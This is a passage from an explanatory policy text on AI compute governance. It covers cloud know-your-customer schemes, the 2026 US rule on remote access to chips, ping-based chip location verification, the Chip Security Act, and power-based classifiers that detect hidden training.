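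Direct tests measure capability more closely than compute does, and a law can combine the two, as the EU's does by letting the AI Office designate smaller models. California considered and dropped a weaker version, which would have let the attorney general propose covering smaller developers, subject to the legislature's approval. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Governor Newsom had made a similar point in 2024, when he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, partly because focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later, he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold.

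Revising the threshold doesn't solve the underlying problem, which Bernardi and colleagues describe as a choice between absolute and relative limits. An absolute limit is set at a fixed level of capability, so as training gets cheaper it applies to more and smaller developers, and eventually perhaps to individuals, which would be impractical and intrusive. A relative limit follows the frontier, so it still covers only a few large companies, but it stops covering a dangerous capability once that capability is no longer new. A model that can help design a toxin is still dangerous when it is two years behind the frontier. Bernardi and colleagues therefore want governments to use the time before such models become widespread to strengthen society's other defences, such as security against cyberattacks.

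## Checking who rents computing power

A group that rents chips to train a dangerous model will not report itself, but the cloud company has to know how many chips the group is using to bill it. Banks must already verify their clients' identities and report suspicious activity. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out large amounts of AI computing power. At the time, American cloud companies did not have to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced chips.

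### What a provider would check

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, describe four roles for such a company. It secures the hardware and the models on it, keeps records, verifies what its customers are doing and enforces the rules when they break them. Suppose a young company called Tarn Analytics asks to rent 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and the law sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A full check might go like this:

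1. Tarn supplies its registration documents. The provider traces the owners, through any holding companies, until it reaches real people, and compares their names with sanctions lists.
2. Tarn states what it wants the chips for. The provider considers whether this is plausible, since a firm of five people that models crop yields would hardly need 5,000 chips.
3. The billing system keeps a running total of chip-hours and converts it to operations. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at best. At 40% of that, one chip-hour is 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP, and Tarn uses about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP a day.
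4. At that rate, Tarn will reach the threshold after 58 days. An alert at 80% of the threshold comes on day 46, which leaves 12 days to ask questions.
5. If Tarn fits a profile that the government has defined as high-risk, the provider reports it. The government can then tell the provider to suspend the account.

Egan and Heim chose total operations as the measure because providers already bill by the chip-hour. Converting chip-hours to operations depends on how fast the chips run, which a bill does not show. If the provider assumed full speed, Tarn would appear to cross the threshold after 23 days. A cautious regulator could make that assumption and let customers prove that they had used less.

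Asking Tarn to state a purpose is the weakest of these checks, because Tarn can lie. But a false statement gives the provider grounds to end the contract, and is evidence if the case reaches court.

As with the predictive policing system, most flagged customers will be innocent. Suppose a provider has 2,000 customers of this size and five of them mean harm. If the checks flag four of those five and 1% of the rest, they flag about 24 customers, a precision of 17%. But at first, flagged customers are only asked for more documents.

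### The American proposal of 2024

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. The proposal drew on President Trump's January 2021 order about foreign hackers who rent American servers, and on President Biden's Executive Order 14110.

Each provider would have needed a written programme for verifying foreign customers and the people who ultimately own them, and would have had to make its foreign resellers do the same. The verification duty would have applied to rentals of any size, even one small server for a website. Providers would also have had to report any deal that could let a foreign customer train a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The department left the technical definition of such a model for later.

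It had not issued a final version when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. The 2021 order remained in force, but the government has since relied mainly on export controls. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it a condition of some chip exports that buyers run know-your-customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access.

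### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. But it advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing capacity was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). If a data centre in Malaysia had chips that a Chinese company could not import without a licence, the company could still rent time on them. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, sold this kind of access.

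The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) It is an "interim final" rule, which means it applies while the government collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department used a 2018 law to skip the usual notice and comment beforehand.

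Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre providing more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. There are more than 20 such countries, and a company counts as based in one if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. In American export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't avoid the requirement by ignoring obvious signs. BIS will decide applications case by case.

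AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule as treating remote access as an export, but the licence is for the chips. Wiley's lawyers read the rule as narrowing the old advice without overturning it. A Chinese company renting from a data centre in Virginia seems to fall outside the rule, because those chips never leave the United States.

Several provisions make the rule harder to avoid. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, explains them:

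- Linked data centres count as one. These are sites networked to share resources, balance work and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator with 500 H100s for Chinese customers in each of two linked buildings would therefore be over the limit.
- The duty can arise after the sale. If a data centre buys chips for European customers and later switches them to a Chinese one, whoever makes the change needs a licence, even if they took no part in the original purchase.
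- It makes no difference how small a part of a foreign-made server the American technology is. Other export rules often exempt products with little American content.

Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements contestable. The operators could point to official advice that renting was allowed.

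The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. BIS considers them a smaller threat to national security. The exception gives a Chinese video company a reason to claim that it uses all its rented chips to recommend videos, and the operator may struggle to tell whether the company is using some to train a language model instead.

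A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this part if monthly reports are filed. The exemption does not cover the remote-access part, so an American cloud company can receive chips in Malaysia without a licence unless it will rent more than the threshold to Chinese companies. The rule also formally cancels Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced, along with its controls on model weights.

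### What 12 million units can do

TPP measures a chip's speed, adjusted for the precision of its arithmetic:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length,

where the bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works with. If a chip can work at several precisions, the highest result counts. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The aggregate is the sum over all the chips, as the copy of the export regulations on CustomsMobile sets out. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s (12,000,000 / 15,800), or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each.

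The number of chips falls as they improve, but the computing power stays the same. For 16-bit training, the threshold allows at most

12,000,000 × 10^12 / 16 = 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second.

At 40% utilisation, that is 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take 3.3 million seconds, or about 39 days, and a run of 10^26 FLOP more than ten years. Training with 8-bit numbers could halve both times. In a year of 16-bit training, a customer just under the threshold could use about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than the European threshold for systemic risk.

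This limit would stop a Chinese company from training a frontier model at one rented site in a reasonable time. It would still allow the company to train smaller models and do a great deal of fine-tuning.

The American rule limits the capacity a data centre provides at any one time, whereas Egan and Heim would count the total operations a customer uses. A capacity limit is simpler to apply, because the provider can check it when the customer signs the contract, without estimating utilisation. But a customer with 750 H100s could use another 10^24 FLOP every 39 days without ever reaching the capacity limit, and counting total operations would eventually identify that customer.

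### Shell companies

The rule covers a company's ultimate parent as well as its immediate owner. A Singapore company counts as Chinese if its owner is a Cayman Islands company that belongs to a company in Shenzhen. BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

This fails when the paperwork is false. A local resident might own the Singapore company on paper, rent 2,000 chips and let engineers in Shenzhen use them. The rule also covers indirect access, but someone has to discover it. A provider could look for payments from an unrelated company, a customer with no staff or products, or logins mostly from another country. None of these is proof, and a careful customer can hide its location by connecting through a server in Singapore.

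The profits from evasion can also be enough to pay for good disguises. Johnson cites reports that Megaspeed and Nvidia made $12 billion in chip deals, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Reselling chips is smuggling rather than renting, but an intermediary can hide who rents computing power in much the same way as it can hide who buys chips.

### Spreading the work across providers

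A customer can stay below a threshold by renting from several companies. In banking, splitting a large cash deposit into small ones to avoid a report is called structuring. Seferis and Fist (2025) call the AI version compute structuring, and conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that authorities can probably detect it.

Detecting a customer who splits work among providers requires someone to add up the customer's total use. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP and a group needs twice that. If it divides the work equally among five providers, each sees 4 × 10^24 FLOP and has nothing to report. But if every provider had to tell a central agency about customers who used more than 10^24 FLOP, the agency could match the customers' names and owners and find the total. The group would then need at least 20 accounts to avoid all the reports, and if the agency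 can trace owners, each account would need a convincing separate identity. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours on H100s, which would cost $1.4 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour, so the agency would receive no reports about small businesses or students.

Splitting a single training run across clouds is also awkward, because chips that train one model together normally exchange data constantly over very fast connections, which separate clouds don't have. The group could use federated learning, in which the sites exchange only occasional updates. This takes extra work to do well, and regularly transferring very large files might attract attention, although many honest customers do the same. Separate jobs, such as fine-tuning twenty different models, can be split without any connection between the clouds.

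The November rule is vulnerable to this because it counts computing power by data centre or linked group. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators would have 3,500 in total but would seem to stay below the threshold at each one. If it then connected the sites itself, lawyers could argue over whether they had become linked data centres. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and how it adds up sites as key issues for companies to raise in their comments.

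### Chips that nobody rents out

A company that owns its chips has no provider to check it. The earlier example, a run of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, needed 290 chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, they would cost nearly $9 million, which is too much for most criminals but not for a state or a wealthy company. Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies could keep similar records of their own internal use. That might work for a firm that wants to obey the law, but for others, the chip seller is the last outsider with a chance to ask questions.

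A customer can also go to a cloud company in a country with no such checks. The United States has some power over foreign cloud companies because nearly all of them want American-designed chips, and the November rule uses that power. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions and new licence requirements. None of this would work against a Chinese cloud company that uses Chinese chips. Egan and Heim therefore think that such a scheme will need international agreement to be effective in the long term.

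### The costs to business and privacy

Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese access to American chips through the cloud. They expected a ban to make American companies lose market share while China built its own supply or found access elsewhere. They preferred monitoring and targeted limits, because a provider can see how much computing power a customer uses and cut it off at any time, whereas a government cannot recall an exported chip.

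Sellers are treating the November rule rather like a complete ban, although it still allows some rentals. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that sellers now refuse to supply specialist AI clouds that rent any capacity to Chinese firms. Nvidia had already told foreign clouds to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026), and one reaction was that this would "definitely hurt business". A Chinese start-up that needs ten chips may therefore lose access, even though the rule would let it rent them.

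AIAIAI.FYI, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the rule. Some of it may return, because the figure comes from the first few weeks, when banks had put related loans on hold and nobody knew how BIS would treat licence applications. SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese companies may train models at home and run them in foreign data centres. The United States would then no longer be able to see the training, as Egan and Heim feared.

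Supporters of the rule reply convincingly that requiring a licence for chips made little sense while the same company could rent thousands of them elsewhere. SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that Congress has real concerns about Chinese access and that more legislation is on the way.

The strength of the privacy objection depends on who has to be checked. Providers already know how many chip-hours each customer uses, so Egan and Heim argue that their scheme needs no sacrifice of privacy. But identity documents, ownership records and stated purposes would be new information, and providers would pass some of it to the government. Journalists and exiled activists have good reason to stay out of such files. The files would also contain copies of passports, which would attract the fraud group.

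A high threshold for checks addresses most of these concerns. Very few individuals rent hundreds of advanced chips, and the companies that do can hardly expect anonymity from their supplier. The 2024 proposal was much more intrusive because it would have covered foreign customers of every size. It might also have faced constitutional challenges, as mandatory monitoring often does in the United States.

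### Why the rule does little about criminals

The three schemes look for different people:

| Scheme | Whom the provider or supplier must check | What triggers further duties |
|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's proposal | Customers using large amounts of computing power | Total operations, or a high-risk profile |
| US proposal of January 2024 | All foreign customers of American cloud companies | A deal that could train a large model useful for cyberattacks |
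| US rule of November 2026 | Customers of data centres abroad | Over 12,000,000 TPP for companies based in China or another embargoed country |

The November rule is an export control. BIS wants to keep foreign rivals from using American technology for weapons, espionage and disinformation, and the rule's main test is where a company has its headquarters. It therefore covers a Chinese carmaker that rents 1,000 H100s in Indonesia to train a harmless translation model, but not a French criminal group that rents the same chips to train a model for breaking into networks, even if the group gives its real name.

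Most criminals would be far below the threshold. The fine-tuning job in the previous section needed only eight chips, and eight H100s have about 1% of the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. The same eight chips could run an open-weight model for the fraud group. If the model uses 40 billion parameters for each token and the chips work at 10% of their top speed, they would produce about 10,000 tokens a second, enough for 1.7 million 500-token scam messages a day.

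Basic identity checks on every customer would do more against such a group than any compute threshold. They would force it to use stolen documents or a front company, and give the police a lead after a crime. But they would also record the identities of every cloud company's honest customers, while the people they are meant to catch could move to a less careful provider or buy eight chips of their own.

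## Tracking where AI chips are

A government that licenses AI chip exports learns where the buyer promises to install the chips, but not where they are a year later. Location verification means checking where a chip is after its sale. It could reveal that a data centre in Malaysia no longer holds the 2,000 chips it bought, which an identity check on the buyer would not show.

### How chips reach the wrong country

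The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviews Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) about how smugglers evade the restrictions. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is an opportunity to divert it. Most chips sold abroad are also made outside the United States, where American police can do little. Chip makers may know no more than the government about where the chips go. In *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, Caro (2026) writes that Nvidia "grew rich without knowing where its chips went".

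AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers sent more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months. A federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company, helped divert Nvidia technology to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

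Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, with about as much total computing power as one or two leading AI supercomputers had in early 2026. If the chips were all H100s running together at 40% of their top speed, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in less than a week. But they are probably spread among many buyers.

The estimate is very uncertain because researchers have to guess how much smuggling remains hidden. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes, which together give a minimum. The true total is twice the known total if half of all smuggling is hidden, and ten times the known total if 90% is hidden.

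### Measuring distance by delay

The method that CSET prefers measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. It is known as ping-based or delay-based location verification, and a typical version works like this:

1. The chip maker puts a secret key inside each chip and keeps a record of the matching public key, which can check the chip's signatures but cannot produce them.
2. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
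3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second. If the reply arrives after t seconds, the signal has gone there and back in that time, so

distance ≤ 200,000 × t / 2 km.

A round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 km from the server. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and equipment along the way adds delay.

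Response times are often enough to show that a chip is not in a particular country. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, and the mainland is farther. A chip in China would therefore need at least about 20 milliseconds to respond to a server in Singapore over fibre, so a chip that responds in five milliseconds is not in China. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a think-tank paper, says the method is much less precise than GPS but precise enough for enforcing export controls.

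A smuggler can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not nearer. Any delay, whether from a busy network or a deliberate pause, lengthens the round trip and so raises the upper limit on the chip's distance. To shorten the trip, the smuggler would have to sign the random number in the challenge before receiving it, which nobody can do. The server can therefore send several challenges and use only the fastest reply. If five replies take 31, 9, 14, 10 and 22 milliseconds, the chip was within 900 km of the server when it sent the second reply.

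Radio and laser links through air or space carry signals at nearly 300,000 km a second, faster than fibre does, so a smuggler who built such a link could reply sooner. A cautious verifier would use that higher speed in the formula, and a 10-millisecond reply would then place the chip within 1,500 km.

The method works less well near borders. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there would need the chip's reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule China out, even assuming signals travel only at fibre speed. The chip might take longer than that just to calculate its signature. Each millisecond of unexplained delay adds 100 km to the possible distance.

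### Stolen keys and silent chips

All of this depends on the secret key staying in the chip. A smuggler who copied the key could leave a cheap computer in Singapore to sign the challenges while the real chip worked in Shenzhen. This is a realistic danger, since the TEE.fail attack extracted signing keys from the secure enclaves of server processors. The key also has to be inside the processor itself, or a smuggler could remove the part that holds it and leave it in Singapore. Forwarding the challenges from Singapore to Shenzhen would not work, because the replies would arrive too late.

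Taking the chip offline is much easier. If a smuggled chip is in a data centre without an internet connection, the authorities learn only that it has stopped responding. A missing reply warrants questions but does not prove smuggling, because an honest data centre may also block such messages for security or have a breakdown. The number of missing replies helps to distinguish these cases. If three chips in a data centre of 5,000 stop responding, they have probably broken, but if 2,000 stop in the same week, somebody should inspect the site.

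### Registries, inspections and hidden trackers

Investigators also need to know where each chip is supposed to be. A chip registry would list every advanced chip's serial number, owner and approved location, and owners would have to update it whenever they sold or moved a chip. A registry contains only what owners report, so IAPS suggests combining a central registry with delay-based checks. If a chip stopped responding from its approved location, investigators could look up its last registered owner.

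An inspector can visit a data centre and compare serial numbers with the registry without checking every chip. If a tenth of the chips are missing, a random sample of 44 entries has a 99% chance of including at least one missing chip, because 1 − 0.9^44 ≈ 0.99. If only 1% are missing, she needs a sample of about 300 for a 95% chance of including one. She has to choose the sample herself and arrive without much warning, or the owner could bring chips back for the day. She also needs the host country's cooperation.

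American investigators have secretly put location trackers in shipments they thought smugglers were likely to divert, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The article names Dell, Super Micro, Nvidia and AMD among the manufacturers. A tracker can show investigators a smuggling route and provide evidence for a trial. But it is separate from the chip, so anyone who finds it can remove it. Investigators also have to guess which shipments to track.

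### CSET's comparison of methods

Feldgoise and his colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen reviewed five kinds of method, including geolocation, which has three main types. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. The others all fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability. The table gives an example of how an owner might defeat each one.

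| Method | What happens | A way to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the site | Bring the chips back for an announced visit |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner posts chips to an inspector | Post them from another country through an intermediary |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | Film them at a different site |
| Inventory software | The owner's system reports on its chips | Alter the reports |
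| Geolocation by GPS | The chip's position comes from satellite signals | Transmit false signals |
| Geolocation by network | The position comes from the networks the chip connects to | Route the traffic through another country |
| Geolocation by ping | A trusted server times the chip's reply | Copy the secret key |

The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two qualifying methods. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. One likely reason is that pings cost little to repeat once the system exists. To illustrate with invented figures, a system that cost $10 million a year might check a million chips every day, while the same money would pay for 500 inspections at $20,000 each. An inspection would also miss any chips that a data centre sold afterwards.

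The ranking held in every scenario, which is reassuring because nobody knows the real costs or the real amount of smuggling. But the simulations compared pings only with inspections, and Feldgoise warns that pings have serious limitations. He expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but he thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling they would deter. CSET advises letting companies start with any method that meets the four criteria and using inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up leads.

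Those leads would be valuable to BIS, the export-control office. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the office's resources as extremely constrained.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill that Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make such checks compulsory. It would require high-performance AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, and exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering (CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*). Eight House members from both parties introduced their own version on 15 May (Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025)).

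The bill originally set a deadline of 180 days after it became law. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 allows a year. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes that version's main provisions. The mechanism can be software, firmware (the built-in code that controls hardware), hardware or a physical measure. It must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, "to the maximum extent practicable", with techniques feasible on the day the Act becomes law.

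The committee's version lets the Commerce Department choose from about four options, including periodic audits at the buyer's site and ping-based verification. The department needs to use only one. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also lists formal statements from companies. Statements would be the weakest option, because a smuggler can sign a false one.

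Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The criticism is fair, though the Commerce Department could still require surprise visits. Rehman also thinks a year is too long. By comparison, Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists possible checks that could be in place in about a year.

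The requirement Rehman quotes applies to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. It would therefore do little about chips already in China before it took effect. It also seems to leave out chips sold inside the United States, which a smuggler could buy and take abroad.

### The December 2026 defence bill

The Chip Security Act is now part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A senior House Republican released the bill's text on 8 December 2026. According to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. It also contains the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would push American allies to sell China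 less chipmaking equipment.

As of 9 December, the House had not voted, but The Business Times expected Congress to pass the measures within days. With a one-year deadline, exporters would not have to comply until late 2027.

Being included in an early draft would not have guaranteed this outcome. In 2025, with White House support, Nvidia led a lobbying campaign that got a similar measure removed from that year's defence bill. The Megaspeed case has since made Congress much less sympathetic to Nvidia. In early December, senators asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whether he had knowingly helped chips reach China. They also asked about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation, and Huang denied sharing sensitive information.

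### What Nvidia told Representative Foster

Bill Foster, a Democratic representative and former physicist who co-sponsors the bill, has long argued that the technology is ready. In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, he said that much of it was already built into Nvidia's chips, and independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

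Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had disagreed with that in private. According to Newsroom America's report of his account, they never put anything in writing, but their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this, so the only evidence is the word of Foster, who wants the bill to pass.

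His account is plausible, however, because Nvidia already sells something similar. In December 2025, it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres, and confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in. Nvidia would not discuss whether the tool could prevent smuggling. A smuggler would have no reason to switch on a voluntary tool, and a compulsory one would need stronger protection against tampering.

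The two sides may partly be answering different questions. Nvidia can probably make a chip answer a ping, as Foster says. But nobody has tested whether such a system would keep working for years against smugglers who own the hardware and can make millions by defeating it, so the association is right to call it untested. The lack of testing is a weak reason not to start, though it does justify starting with a trial and some inspections.

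### Back doors and kill switches

China considers chip tracking a security threat. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors (hidden ways to enter or control a device) in the H20 chip (Schneier (2025), *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). A year later, when the three chip measures were moving into the defence bill, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Nvidia says its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

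Pinging a chip to check its location doesn't require a back door. The chip's reply contains only a signed random number, which shows that the chip is on and the farthest away it could be, but not what it is computing. Kill switches, which let someone disable a chip remotely, and geofences, which stop a chip from working outside an approved area, are much more intrusive.

CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, says that the Act explicitly forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes only bars anyone from interpreting the Act as requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". That wording alone would not stop a company from adding such a mechanism voluntarily.

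Without a kill switch, a smuggler can ignore the pings, and under the Chip Security Act a chip that never responds could keep working. A reader of Schneier's blog wrote that remote-management software in a Chinese server farm that blocks outside connections must either do nothing or disable the chip.

Foster wants to go further. In 2025, he was already planning rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. He now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, and the system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. This would hinder smugglers far more than a ping does. It would also make China's objection much stronger, because a government that can withhold a licence can shut down a foreign customer's data centre. Buyers in other countries would have the same worry, and a fault in the licensing system could disable honest customers'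 chips.

### A known location and an unknown use

A chip can be where its owner promised and still be used for harm. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which would reply to a ping in the same way whether it was running cloud services for an American company or was part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. A Chinese company can also avoid the need to smuggle chips by renting them remotely.

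The same article argues that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale because it would need vast infrastructure and reliable international cooperation. Pings avoid some of this difficulty, since they need only a modest number of servers and an occasional reply. But they cannot show who controls a machine, and the article's main objection is that a location means little without that information.

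Location checks would most hinder a state agency in an embargoed country that relies on smuggled chips to profile its population. The checks would make new chips harder to obtain, though the agency could keep using those it already had. They would be less effective against the fraud group, which could buy its eight chips legally in France and answer every ping from there.

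## Detecting what chips are being used for

Workload classification uses physical signals such as power draw to try to infer what kind of work a chip is doing, which the chip's location does not reveal. A regulator could use it to check independently the training that developers report. A cloud company could use it to detect when a customer who rented chips to run a chatbot is training a model instead.

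### Why training leaves a different trace

Inference and training both run a model forwards, from an input to a prediction, but training adds two steps. The backward pass calculates how each weight contributed to the prediction's error, and the update then changes the weights. These extra steps mean that training on a piece of text takes roughly three times as much energy as running the model on it.

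During the weight update, the chip spends most of its time moving weights to and from memory, so its calculating circuits are less busy and its power draw briefly dips. When many chips train one model together, they all calculate at the same time and then all exchange results, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls about once a second. Power draw is less regular during inference, because requests arrive at random and the mix of work keeps changing.

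A chip can be heavily used without training a model. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested 286 configurations of non-training workloads and found that in 35% of them, the ratio of calculation to memory traffic fell within the range typical of training. A classifier therefore has to track how the signals change over time.

### Training and testing a classifier

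Nvidia's chips already provide readings of their own condition. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine of these once a second: power, temperature, how busy the processor and memory were, the amount of memory in use, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

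They built and tested the classifier as follows:

1. Software cut each run into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each window, such as the average power, how much it varied and how regularly it repeated.
2. A program built 400 decision trees from windows whose correct labels it had. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, and the trees together give a probability that the chip is training.
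3. The researchers tested the trees on runs that had played no part in building them. They kept all the windows from a run together, because otherwise the classifier could have scored well just by matching near-identical windows.
4. A cut-off turned the probability into an alert. A regulator might choose a low cut-off to miss fewer training runs, and a cloud company a high one to bother fewer customers.

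The classifier labelled 98.2% of the windows correctly, with a recall of 98.9% and a false-positive rate of 3.06%. When the researchers left one chip model out of the training data and tested on that model, accuracy was at least 99%, so a regulator may not need to retrain the classifier for every new Nvidia chip. The tests covered only Nvidia chips, with at most eight working together, whereas frontier training uses thousands.

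Rahman and Tajdari also tested 20 families of disguised training. A classifier that learned only from undisguised work missed one kind completely. When the classifier learned from other disguises and was tested on each unfamiliar one, it detected more than 90% of the training in 15 of the 20 families. In the hardest round, where the evader had inside knowledge of an earlier classifier, detection fell to between 43% and 87%. Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it caught every case. A regulator would therefore need to keep collecting examples and keep the details of its classifier secret.

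### Measuring power from outside

An inspector may not trust readings that come from the operator's own chips. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and measured the current about ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

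The researchers made another 680 recordings of disguised training. They tested the classifier on each of the four disguises after it had learned from examples of the others. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the fourth. An extra test that looked for the dip during the update raised the lowest figure to 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69% on the four models where the researchers measured this.

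These results may not carry over to a working data centre, because Gargiulo and Kulp used only one chip and their inference recordings covered the reading of prompts but not the writing of answers. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, later tested Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on new recordings from an H200. One classified all the prompt reading as training. The other did so only 2.4% of the time but completely missed one of the disguised training runs.

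The external sensor also has practical drawbacks. Somebody has to install and guard it, which probably means a continuous presence on site. Detailed physical measurements can also reveal more than the type of work. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used such signals to recover a model's design, its weights or even a user's text, so the inspector's recordings would need protection.

### Why most alerts would be false

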